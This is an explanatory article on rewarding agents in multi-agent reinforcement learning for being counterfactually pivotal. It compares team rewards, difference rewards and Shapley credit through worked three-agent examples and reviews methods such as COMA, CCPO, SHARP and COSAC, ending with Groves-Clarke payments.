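# Rewarding AI agents for being counterfactually pivotal rather than for outcomes

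## What it means to pay an agent for being pivotal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs, called agents, to do a job together by trial and error. Each agent observes part of the situation, acts, and then receives a number called its reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. An agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a probability for each possible action given what the agent has observed so far. The agents might be units in a computer game, routers in a network, or copies of a language model that plan, search and write for one another.

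Whoever trains a team of AI agents has to decide how to reward each one. The simplest choice is a team reward, which gives every agent the same score based on the team's result. The alternative is to reward each agent for the difference between the team's result and what the team would have achieved without that agent. An agent is pivotal if its absence would change the outcome, so this second method rewards agents for being pivotal.

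### The credit assignment problem

A team reward is the same for an agent that did most of the work and one that did none, so an agent can't tell from its own reward whether its actions mattered. Working out who contributed what is called the multi-agent credit assignment problem. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem when training teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft. While an agent's teammates are still trying different actions, the shared reward changes with what they try, which makes the agent's learning signal very noisy, particularly in large teams.

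A small example shows where the noise comes from. Three agents, A, B and C, share a job that earns the team 12 if at least two of them work and 0 otherwise. Assume for now that working carries no penalty, and that B and C are early in learning, so each works at random half the time. If A works, the job fails only when B and C both idle, so it succeeds three times in four and the team reward averages 9. If A idles, the job succeeds only when B and C both work, and the average is 3. Working is clearly better, but A needs many attempts to learn this from the team reward, because each result also depends on what B and C happen to do. A gets 12 in a quarter of the attempts in which it idles, and 0 in a quarter of those in which it works.

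Splitting the score equally doesn't help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Shapley Q-value* that this is equivalent to giving every agent the whole score, because dividing a reward by a constant doesn't change which policy maximises it. Whether each agent gets 12 or 4, the idler gets as much as the workers, so when work takes effort, an agent can free-ride by leaving it to others and still sharing in the reward.

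Teams of language models have the same problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of models in which a "Thinker" writes reasoning about a mathematics problem and a "Solver" reads it and gives the answer. In some pairings, the Solver does better alone than with the Thinker's help. Under a team reward, the Thinker would still receive the full reward whenever the Solver answered correctly, so training would reinforce useless or harmful reasoning.

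The subject here is credit between agents. A related problem is credit over time, or working out which of an agent's many steps led to the result. Most recent work on credit assignment for language models concerns this second problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit, and classes only four of them as methods for teams.

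### Counterfactual credit

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let $S$ be any set of agents, and let the value function $v(S)$ be the value that this set can produce without the others. In the example, $v(S)$ is 12 if $S$ has two or three members and 0 if it has one or none. Let $N$ be the set of agents that actually work on the job. The counterfactual credit of agent $i$ is

$$c_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

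the team's outcome minus the outcome had $i$ been absent. The same quantity goes by the names difference reward, marginal contribution and leave-one-out credit.

"Absent" needs some care. A robot in a corridor doesn't vanish when it stops contributing, and a pipeline of language models may not run at all with one of them missing. Li and colleagues can remove the Thinker by having the Solver answer straight from the question, but if they removed the Solver there would be no answer to score. So a designer has to choose a baseline, meaning whatever stands in for the agent in the imagined alternative. It can be the agent's absence, its average action, or a fixed default action, as in the version that *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) gives:

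$$R(s, a) - R(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle).$$

Here $R$ is the team reward, $s$ the situation, $a$ the actions of all the agents, $a^{-i}$ the actions of everyone except $i$, and $c^i$ the default action (distinct from the credit $c_i$ above). In the three-agent job, the natural default is to idle, which is equivalent to being absent.

If all three agents work, the job would still have succeeded without any one of them, so no agent is pivotal and each gets a credit of 12 − 12 = 0. If only A and B work, the job would have failed without either one, so A and B each get 12 − 0 = 12 and C gets 0. The credits total 0 in the first case and 24 in the second, though the job is worth 12 in both.

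Counterfactual credits need not add up to the total result, because each one compares the real outcome with a different imagined one, in which a single agent is gone and the others carry on as before. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lectures on game theory by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the general version: if a group produces 1 together and nothing when any member is missing, every member's marginal contribution is 1, and the group can't pay everyone that much. A firm couldn't pay its workers this way, but the problem matters less in training software, where rewards are only numbers and nobody has to fund them. Still, the credits are not shares of the result. Li and colleagues count it an advantage that a redundant agent gets exactly 0, since training then no longer reinforces whatever it was doing. That seems right for a Thinker that the Solver doesn't need. But when three workers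 do a job that needs two, each is individually redundant and gets 0, even though the job fails if two of them leave.

### Shapley credit

Shapley credit does add up. Imagine that the team assembles one agent at a time, in some order, and credit each agent with the value its arrival adds. Then average over all the possible orders. With three agents there are six, and in each of them the second arrival is the one that turns failure into success:

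| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

Every row sums to 12 because the team's value starts at 0 and ends at 12, and each entry is the change in value when one agent joins. The averages therefore also sum to 12. By the same argument, the averages sum to the outcome for any value function that gives the empty set 0.

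Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set $S$ of agents already present when $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For A, the sets {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6, and A adds 12 to each. The empty set and {B, C} each have weight 1/3, but A adds nothing to either. A's total is 2 + 2 = 4, as in the table. Counterfactual credit uses only the comparison in which all the other agents are already present, which for A is {B, C}.

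If only A and B work, there are two orders, the later arrival adds 12 in each, and both agents get 6. C gets nothing. (Running the calculation over what all three agents *could* have done would give C a credit of 4 for idling, which is no use for training, so the calculation has to cover the work actually done.)

| Who works | Outcome | Team reward | Counterfactual credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
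| A, B and C | 12 | 12 each | 0 each (sum 0) | 4 each (sum 12) |
| A and B | 12 | 12 each | A and B 12, C 0 (sum 24) | A and B 6, C 0 (sum 12) |
| A alone, or nobody | 0 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Why average over orders, rather than split the value in some other way? The standard answer is a theorem. Jackson and colleagues state it with four requirements, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the value that the whole team produces.
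- **Symmetry:** two agents that would add the same amount to every set of the others get the same credit.
- **Null player:** an agent that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a job consists of two separate parts, an agent's credit for the whole is the sum of its credits for the parts.

Shapley credit is the only rule that meets all four. In the three-agent job, efficiency and symmetry alone determine the credit, because the agents are interchangeable and each must get a third of 12, which is 4. If the job is combined with a separate task worth 6 that only A can do, then by additivity A's credit rises to 10 and the others stay at 4.

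Counterfactual credit also meets three of the axioms, failing only efficiency. It treats interchangeable agents alike, gives null players nothing and adds up across separate jobs. A redundant agent is not necessarily a null player. When all three agents work, each is redundant, but none is a null player, because each would add 12 by joining one other agent working alone.

In practice, Shapley credit and counterfactual credit differ mainly in how much they give a replaceable agent. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives an example in which two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. The Shapley value is about 67 cents for the owner of the left glove and about 17 cents for each of the others. Under pure competition the price of a right glove would be zero, and its owner's counterfactual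 credit is also zero, since the other right glove would do just as well. Shapley's value still gives the owners of right gloves something for their bargaining power. Shapley-style credit may also reward less pivotal work in language-model teams. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares the two kinds of credit and reports that Shapley-style credit tended to reward agents for reviewing each other's work and building consensus, which made the discussion more coherent but had little influence on the decisive steps of the reasoning.

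The labels in this literature aren't always reliable. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method for language-model teams, as based on Shapley credit and gives the formula above. But it then computes each worker's credit as the accuracy of the finished run minus the accuracy with that worker masked out. This is counterfactual credit, which would give each agent in the three-agent job 0 rather than 4.

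### Where the ideas come from

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published what is now called the Shapley value, a way to divide what the members of a coalition win together. A year later, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied it to voting. In its model, the members of a committee join a motion in random order, and the member whose vote first carries it is pivotal in that order. A member's Shapley–Shubik power index is the probability of being pivotal. In a committee whose members hold 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes and need 4 to pass a motion, the member with 3 votes is pivotal in 12 of the 24 orders and each of the others in 4, so the member with 2 votes has no more power than a member with 1. The three-agent job is a majority vote among equals with a prize of 12, so each agent has an index of one third and a Shapley credit of 4.

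"Pivotal" has a slightly different meaning there. Every order in which the motion passes has exactly one pivotal member, which is why the indices sum to 1. Under counterfactual credit, an agent is pivotal if its absence would change the outcome, so there may be no pivotal agents, or several. If all four committee members vote yes, none of them is pivotal, because the motion would still pass if any one of them were absent. From here on, "pivotal" has the counterfactual meaning unless the text mentions an order.

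The idea was first applied to learning agents in engineering. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, wanted to control large systems, such as satellite constellations and communication networks, with little central direction by running a learning algorithm on each component. One of the rewards they considered, which they named the "wonderful life utility", compares the world as it is with a world in which the component never existed. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces a line from this work on difference rewards to Foerster and colleagues, who estimated the comparison with a neural network. Two years after Foerster's work, Wang and colleagues introduced the average over orders, and by 2026 researchers had applied both kinds of credit to language models.

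### Does credit lead to the best outcome?

The axioms concern fair division. They don't cover what agents will do once their reward depends on the rule, and for that one needs the idea of a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $a_i$ its choice and $a_{-i}$ the choices of the others, the choices $a^*$ form a Nash equilibrium when, for every agent $i$ and every alternative $a_i$,

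$$r_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge r_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*).$$

In the three-agent job, all three agents idling is an equilibrium under the team reward and both kinds of credit, because an agent that starts working alone achieves nothing and earns no reward. So none of these rewards guarantees a good result.

The credits can also change when the outcome doesn't. Suppose A and B are already working and C joins them. The job is still worth 12, but C's Shapley credit rises from 0 to 4, while A's and B's each fall from 6 to 4. C's counterfactual credit stays at 0, and A's and B's each fall from 12 to 0. Conversely, when all three are working, A's counterfactual credit rises from 0 to 12 if B or C stops. Wolpert and Tumer wanted rewards that produce a good result for the whole system when each agent pursues its own reward. Any scheme that rewards agents for being pivotal can be tested the same way, by checking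 whether an agent that maximises its credit also does what is best for the team.

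## How counterfactual credit is computed in training

Agent $i$'s counterfactual credit is the difference between the team's actual score and the score it would have had without agent $i$. A training run records only the actual score, so the trainer has to run the team again without the agent or estimate the missing score.

### From a recorded run to an update

The procedure for one agent goes like this:

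1. Run the whole team on a task, and record what each agent observed and did and what reward the team got.
2. Choose a baseline for agent $i$.
3. Find the reward the team would have got with the baseline in the agent's place, by re-running the task or by asking a fitted model.
4. Subtract that from the actual reward. The difference is the credit $c_i$.
5. Change the agent's policy so that the recorded action becomes more likely if $c_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

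The last step is usually a policy-gradient update,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, c_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action $a_i$ more likely. Under a team reward, the same formula applies with the team's score in place of $c_i$.

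The three-agent job from the previous section shows what the subtraction gains. The job pays 12 if at least two agents work, and early in learning all three work half the time. Suppose a single parameter controls A's probability of working through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. At a probability of one half, the gradient term is then +½ when A works and −½ when it idles, and the size of A's update depends on the reward as follows:

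| Reward for A | If A works | If A idles | Average update | Variance of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 12 with probability ¾, else 0 | 12 with probability ¼, else 0 | 1.5 | 15.75 |
| Credit against idling | 12 with probability ½, else 0 | always 0 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| Credit against A's average action | 6 with probability ½, else 0 | −6 with probability ½, else 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

All three rewards give A the same average push towards working, but they differ in noise. A needs seven times as many runs under the team reward as under the average-action baseline to estimate the right direction equally well. Credit against idling lies in between, partly because A learns nothing from runs in which it idles, since the real and imagined runs are then identical.

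### What stands in for the agent

Researchers have used at least five baselines, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Baseline | How to get the run without the agent | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Leave the agent out and run the others | The remaining team still produces something to score |
| Fixed default action | Swap in one action picked beforehand, such as idling | A sensible neutral action exists, and a simulator or reward formula can score it |
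| Average action | Score every action the agent might have taken, and weight each by its probability | The actions are few enough to score, or a sample represents them well |
| Resampled action | Draw another action from the agent's policy and let later agents respond | The trainer can restore or model the situation just before the action |
| Masked messages | Blank out the agent's messages in the record and let the others finish | The other models treat a blank as they would treat the agent's absence |

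These five methods measure different quantities. Zhang shows for language models that changing the reference action, or the rule for continuing the run afterwards, changes what the credit measures. Suppose A and B work on the three-agent job while C idles. Compared with idling, A's credit is 12. Compared with A's average action, it is 6 if A usually works half the time, but only 1.2 if A works nine times in ten, because the average action is then nearly as good as the real one. The team needs A just as much in both cases. Average-action credit measures whether a choice was better than the agent's usual choice, which is what a learning algorithm needs, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent is pivotal.

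The trainer also has to decide whether the other agents may react to the change. Holding their actions fixed makes sense when everyone acts at once. In a pipeline, where later agents read what earlier ones wrote, it would hide most of a planner's effect, because the planner affects the outcome mainly through the other agents. But letting them react adds randomness, which can mislead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the step that made a language-model agent fail, explains that resampling one step also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step seems to matter whenever a decisive one follows it. For example, if step 9 went badly by chance, re-running from step 2 often produces a better step 9, and the failure is wrongly attributed to step 2.

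One remedy is to average over fresh continuations on both sides of the subtraction, so that luck in later steps cancels out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead infers the likely chance events from the recorded run and uses them in the imagined one, to keep the comparison consistent with the luck the team actually had.

### Wonderful life and aristocrat utilities

The fixed default and the average action both go back to the engineering work on collectives. In the early 2000s Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, set the two side by side. Let $G$ be the team reward, $z$ the moves of all the agents and $z_{-i}$ the moves of everyone except $i$. The wonderful life utility and the aristocrat utility are

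$$\mathrm{WLU}_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, \mathrm{CL}_i), \qquad \mathrm{AU}_i = G(z) - \mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\bigl[G(z_{-i}, z_i')\bigr].$$

The "clamping parameter" $\mathrm{CL}_i$ is a move fixed in advance, so the first formula measures credit relative to a default action. The second formula compares the agent's move with its average move.

Tumer and Wolpert wanted a private reward that never leads an agent away from the team's goal. A reward meets this condition whenever the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own move. They also wanted the reward to respond strongly to the agent's own move and weakly to everyone else's, a signal-to-noise ratio they called learnability. Under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any reward of this form, but it requires an average that can be hard to compute, while the wonderful life utility needs only one alternative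 move.

Their test problem concerned faulty measuring devices. Each of $m$ devices has a fixed error $a_j$, positive or negative, and the aim is to pick a subset whose errors nearly cancel, by minimising

$$\epsilon = \frac{\bigl|\sum_j n_j a_j\bigr|}{\sum_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is 1 if device $j$ is in the subset and 0 if not. Each device had its own agent, which chose between in and out with a very simple learning rule: keep a running estimate of the reward from each option, give old results less weight, and favour the better option. Tumer and Wolpert ran each method for 200 steps and averaged 1,000 runs.

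With 100 devices, agents trained on the team reward had trouble learning anything, and agents trained on the aristocrat utility did best. A greedy search, which proposed new subsets and kept any improvement, fell between the two. The gap between the aristocrat utility and greedy search widened as the number of devices grew, reaching a factor of 20 at 1,000 devices. Results with the wonderful life utility improved only about as fast as those of random selection, so its agents made little use of the extra choice.

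The counterfactual is easy to compute in this problem because $G$ is a short formula that anyone can recompute after flipping one device. The experiment therefore shows how much a better reward helps when the trainer knows the counterfactual outcome exactly, which is rarely the case with trained agents.

### COMA: estimating the missing outcome with a critic

StarCraft has no such formula, and a trainer can't rewind a battle to see how it would have gone had one unit held its fire. Foerster and colleagues instead trained a neural network, known as a critic, to predict the total future reward from the state of the game and the actions of all the units. Their method, COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), replaces $c_i$ in the update with

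$$A^i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid \tau^i)\, Q(s, \langle a^{-i}, b \rangle).$$

$Q$ is the critic's prediction of future reward, $\tau^i$ is what unit $i$ has seen and done so far, and $b$ runs over the actions it could have taken. This is the aristocrat utility with $Q$ in place of $G$, and it requires no extra simulations or default action.

COMA's critic takes the other units' actions as an input and outputs one value for each action of unit $i$, so a single pass through the network gives every term in the sum. For $n$ units with $|U|$ actions each, this requires $|U|$ outputs, while a network with one output for every combination of actions would need $|U|^n$. With five units and ten actions each, that is 10 outputs instead of 100,000. The critic also takes the state of the whole battlefield as input, but it is used only in training. During play, each unit chooses its actions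 from its own limited view.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update. Call the subtracted sum $B$. It depends on the state and on the other units' actions, but it has the same value whatever unit $i$ does. Its average contribution to the update is therefore

$$\sum_{b} \pi^i(b)\, \nabla \log \pi^i(b) \cdot B \;=\; B \sum_{b} \nabla \pi^i(b) \;=\; B\, \nabla \sum_{b} \pi^i(b) \;=\; B\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

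The first equality holds because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The rest follows because probabilities add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others by the same amount. This is why the average update was 1.5 in every row of the table above. It also settled an old difficulty with the aristocrat utility, whose value depends on the policy it trains. Earlier learning methods that estimated the utility directly had a target that changed with the policy, but in a policy gradient that dependence averages out.

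Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four scenarios with three to five units a side, in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The most informative comparison is with a version that had the same kind of critic but subtracted the situation's average value over all units' actions rather than over one unit's. COMA won 87, 81, 82 and 47 per cent of its battles, while this version won 83, 71, 76 and 39 per cent. The counterfactual baseline therefore added 4 to 10 percentage points, although the error bars overlap in three of the four scenarios. In the hardest scenario, a hand-written rule (advance, then concentrate fire on one enemy at a time) won 63 per cent, well above COMA's average of 47.

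### Teams of language models

With language models, a trainer can often just run the team again, but each extra run takes more compute to generate and score the text.

Counterfactual credit policy optimisation (CCPO), a method from Li and colleagues, uses removal. The Thinker and the Solver make four joint attempts at each mathematics problem, and the Solver makes four more from the question alone. The Thinker's raw credit is the joint score minus the solo score. Training rescales this credit using its recent average and spread, squashes it to between −1 and 1, and then compares it with the other attempts at the same problem. The last step comes from GRPO, a widely used training method that rates each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question.

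The Solver has no such comparison, so its reward is a weighted mix of the joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score when the Thinker has recently been helpful.

The solo attempts don't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the argument given for COMA also applies to the raw difference, and subtracting the solo score doesn't change the average update. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces noise if the solo score is closer than zero is to the best possible baseline. They don't assume that this condition always holds.

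They trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a team reward, using the same models and optimiser. The table gives accuracy on two of their tests. MATH500 resembles the training problems, and AMC23 is a set of competition questions.

| Model (both roles) | MATH500, team reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, team reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
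| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO scores higher on MATH500 in each of these comparisons, but by only 5 to 11 questions out of 500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation. AMC23 has only 40 questions, and the differences there are large and go in both directions. With another optimiser and another model, OLMo 3 7B, the team reward scored higher on MATH500, by 87.0 to 84.4. These results are suggestive at best. Removing the Thinker after training did lower the MATH500 scores of three of the teams, by 1.4 to 4.6 points. This supports the method's purpose, because it shows that their Solvers had not simply learned to ignore the Thinker.

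**SHARP.** *Who Deserves the Reward?* applies masking to a larger team, in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. The same model fills every role, with different instructions for each. Each worker gets the leave-one-out credit described earlier, computed by scoring a right final answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

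Each agent's total reward is 0.9 times the team's score, plus 0.9 times its counterfactual credit, plus 0.1 times a measure of how many of its tool calls were valid. A worker whose absence would have made no difference is therefore still rewarded when the team is right.

A team built on Qwen3-8B averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method that gives all agents the same reward, averaged 30.81, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.89. On the benchmark that supplied the training questions, accuracy was 47.0 with no individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with credit for both. That test set has 200 questions, so the gain from 47.0 to 50.8 is seven or eight questions.

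Masking every worker in turn roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9 per cent less text to answer a question. After training, 13 per cent of worker calls had positive credit and 4 per cent had negative credit. The rest, more than four in five, had none, so for those calls only the other reward terms differed between runs.

**COSAC.** Both methods pay for the missing outcome with extra scored runs. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid this in teams whose members act in a fixed order. They adapt the aristocrat utility to such teams. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the agents' actions in order, agent $k$'s credit is

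$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}],$$

or how much the expected reward changes once agent $k$ has acted. It includes any effect the action has on agents further down the line. Each agent's starting point is the previous agent's end point, so the credits add up to the expected reward for what the team did minus its expected reward beforehand.

To estimate the two expectations, COSAC first fits a simple formula to the rewards from a batch of runs. The basic version adds one term for each agent's action. The current models then generate imaginary continuations from the point where agent $k$ acted, and the formula scores them. Generating the continuations takes computing time, but scoring them requires no new unit tests or judge calls. Free text doesn't come as a short list of actions, so for programming tasks Deshmukh and colleagues group similar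 texts and treat each group as one action.

The first tests of the method used artificial problems in which each agent in turn picks one of four actions. They measured regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best possible. With two agents, training on the team reward gave slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125). With ten agents, it gave higher regret (0.125 against 0.102). A rival method called C3, which actually reruns the rest of the pipeline, had the highest regret at every team size. All the methods were allowed the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 used so many on counterfactual runs that few were left for learning.

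The results with language models are more modest. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a team reward. When it depended on how many agents were right, COSAC still learned faster but finished slightly lower, at 0.903 against 0.922 for the team reward. In a programming team of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, the average over training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the team reward. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 per cent of that gain, and in 22 of 30 paired runs the two methods ended with the same final reward. COSAC seems to speed up learning more than it improves the final team.

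The method also depends on fitting the right formula, and with the wrong one it can do worse than giving no individual credit. Deshmukh and colleagues built a two-agent game that gives a reward of +1 if both agents choose odd numbers or both choose even ones, and −1 otherwise. Neither choice has any value by itself, so a sum of separate terms can't describe the reward. Fitting such a sum gave a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 from a plain team reward. Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered regret to 0.084.

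### The cost of Shapley credit

Removing each agent in turn takes $n + 1$ runs for a team of $n$. Exact Shapley credit needs the value of all $2^n$ subsets of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Language models sample their text, so one run gives only a noisy estimate of a subset's value, and the number of runs needed is higher still.

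Pairs are an exception. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains simulated road users to trip up a driving system, notes that for two agents $i$ and $j$ the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{j\})\bigr].$$

With two agents, removing one leaves the other alone, so the joint run and the two leave-one-out runs provide everything the formula needs. With three agents, each leave-one-out run still includes two agents, so the formula also needs runs of each agent alone.

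For larger teams, the usual method is to average over a random sample of the orders of arrival instead of all of them. For a team of twenty, sampling 100 orders takes 2,000 evaluations instead of a million. If every evaluation is exact, the estimated credits still add up to the team's total, because the agents' additions in each order do, but the individual credits are less accurate. In the three-agent job, an agent adds 12 in a third of the orders and nothing in the rest, so an estimate from 100 orders typically differs from the true value of 4 by about 0.6.

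*Causal Agent Replay* treats the steps of a run as the players and follows each sampled order with its reverse. This helps when an agent's contribution rises or falls steadily with the number already present, since an early arrival in one order is a late arrival in the other. It wouldn't help in the three-agent job, because whoever arrives second also arrives second in the reverse order, which therefore repeats the same numbers. The method avoids another common shortcut, which is to stop working through an order once the partial team seems to have nearly reached the full team's value and give zero to everyone still to come. If the decisive step is among those left out, it gets no credit for that order.

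### Runs unlike anything in training

Every method here relies on a run that the agents don't normally produce. A critic learns from what the team actually does. As the team improves, it stops making certain mistakes, so the critic is trained on few examples of their consequences, even though the baseline may require it to predict them.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* tested its method, Dr.Reinforce, in two grid-world tasks: spreading out over landmarks and chasing a moving prey. Dr.Reinforce computes average-action credit from the true reward formula, while a second version learns the reward with a network. The experiment compared the predictions of that network and of COMA's critic in situations from the agents' own play and in situations sampled uniformly from all possible ones. In the landmark task, the reward network's errors on the uniformly sampled situations grew with team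 size. Agents with the exact formula did well at every team size, but those with the learned network fell behind as the team grew. COMA did worse, and with five or eight predators chasing the prey, it performed worse than agents that each learned separately from the plain team reward.

The harm from a bad estimate depends on where it enters the calculation. The learned version of Dr.Reinforce subtracts its estimate from the reward the team actually received. By the same argument as before, even a badly wrong baseline doesn't change the average update, provided that the agent's own action can't influence it, though the error makes learning noisier and slower. COMA takes both terms of the subtraction from its critic, so if the critic's estimate is wrong for the action the agent actually took, it can point the update in the wrong direction. The harm also depends on the choice of baseline. An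 average over the agent's policy gives little weight to actions the agent rarely takes, whereas a fixed default action counts in full even if the agent stopped taking it long ago.

In language-model teams, the imagined run can be more visibly odd. *Who Deserves the Reward?* includes a transcript in which a worker's search result gives the planner the correct answer, 92 per cent, to a question about population history. When the result is masked, the planner notes the masking in its reasoning and answers 85 per cent from memory. The worker earns full credit for the difference. But a planner that had never had a worker might have approached the question differently, so the credit measures the reply's value to a planner that had asked for it and was relying on it.

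A transcript doesn't capture everything needed to re-run an agent from the middle of it. Zhang points out that feeding the same text back into a model doesn't restore its exact internal state, let alone the state of a website or database it was using. Conditions missing from the log can even make it impossible to tell whether the credit for a choice should be positive or negative. Suppose an agent picks tool 1 on some days and tool 0 on others, guided by something that isn't in the log, and succeeds every time. It may be that tool 1 always works and tool 0 fails on the days when the agent avoids it, or the reverse. The log is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which tool is the better choice.

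Only an actual run with the other tool, from the same starting conditions, could show what difference the choice of tool made. Where a trainer can't restore those conditions exactly, Zhang recommends repeating the run several times with nothing changed. The spread of those results shows how large a credit must be to distinguish it from random variation between runs.

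## When counterfactual credit and the team's outcome agree

In a one-shot game, where all agents act once and at the same time, an agent that maximises its counterfactual credit also picks the best action for the team, given what the others do. The proof relies on assumptions that often don't hold in training. Even if an agent picks the best action given what the others do, the team as a whole can still do badly.

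### The proof

As before, $G$ is the team reward, $z_i$ is agent $i$'s action and $z_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. With $G(z_{-i})$ for the outcome without agent $i$, or with a default action in its place, the agent's credit is

$$D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Now suppose the agent switches from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the others carry on as before. Then

$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i}),$$

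because $G(z_{-i})$ appears in both credits and cancels. The switch changes the agent's credit and the team reward by the same amount, so whichever action is best under one is best under the other. The two rewards therefore have exactly the same Nash equilibria. If the others act at random, averaging both sides over their actions gives the same result.

The three-agent job, which gives the team a reward of 12 if at least two agents work, shows this more clearly when each working agent also reduces the team reward by 1. The last two columns below give the change in the team reward when one agent switches, which equals the change in that agent's credit.

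| Agents working | Net result | If one worker stops | If one idler starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | −1 |
| One | −1 | +1 | +11 |
| Two | 10 | −11 | −1 |
| Three | 9 | +1 | – |

An equilibrium is a row without a positive entry. Under either reward, there are two kinds, "exactly two work" and "nobody works".

In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari measured how much better agents can still learn from counterfactual credit. In one experiment, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, and the goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from counterfactual credit used 3.5 bins on average, while agents that learned from the team reward used 7.8. With counterfactual credit, 64 per cent of runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with none with the team reward. Both groups had the same equilibria,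 so the gap comes entirely from learning.

### Groves and Clarke payments

Economists found the same cancellation while working on a different problem: how to get people to say truthfully what a public decision is worth to them. In the early 1970s Theodore Groves and Edward Clarke described payments that make honesty the best policy. Everyone reports a value for each option, and the group adopts the option $x$ with the highest total. Under a Groves payment, person $i$ then receives the sum of the others' reported values for $x$, minus a term $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports. Counting the option's value to $i$, written $v_i(x)$, person $i$ ends up with

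$$v_i(x) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}),$$

where the hats mark reported values. This is the group's total minus something $i$ can't affect, the same form as $D_i$. Person $i$ therefore wants the group to pick the option with the highest total, and an honest report makes it do so.

Clarke's version sets $h_i$ to the highest total the others could have reached without $i$. Suppose Ann values option X at 5, Bob values option Y at 3, and Carol values Y at 4. Y wins by 7 to 5. Without Carol, X would have won by 5 to 3, so Carol's report lowers the others' total from 5 to 3, and Carol pays the difference of 2. That leaves Carol with 4 − 2 = 2, which is the group's total with Carol (7) minus its total without (5). By the same reasoning, Bob pays 1 and also keeps 2. Ann's report doesn't change the decision, so Ann pays nothing. Only people whose reports change the decision pay,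 which is why economists also call the scheme the pivotal mechanism.

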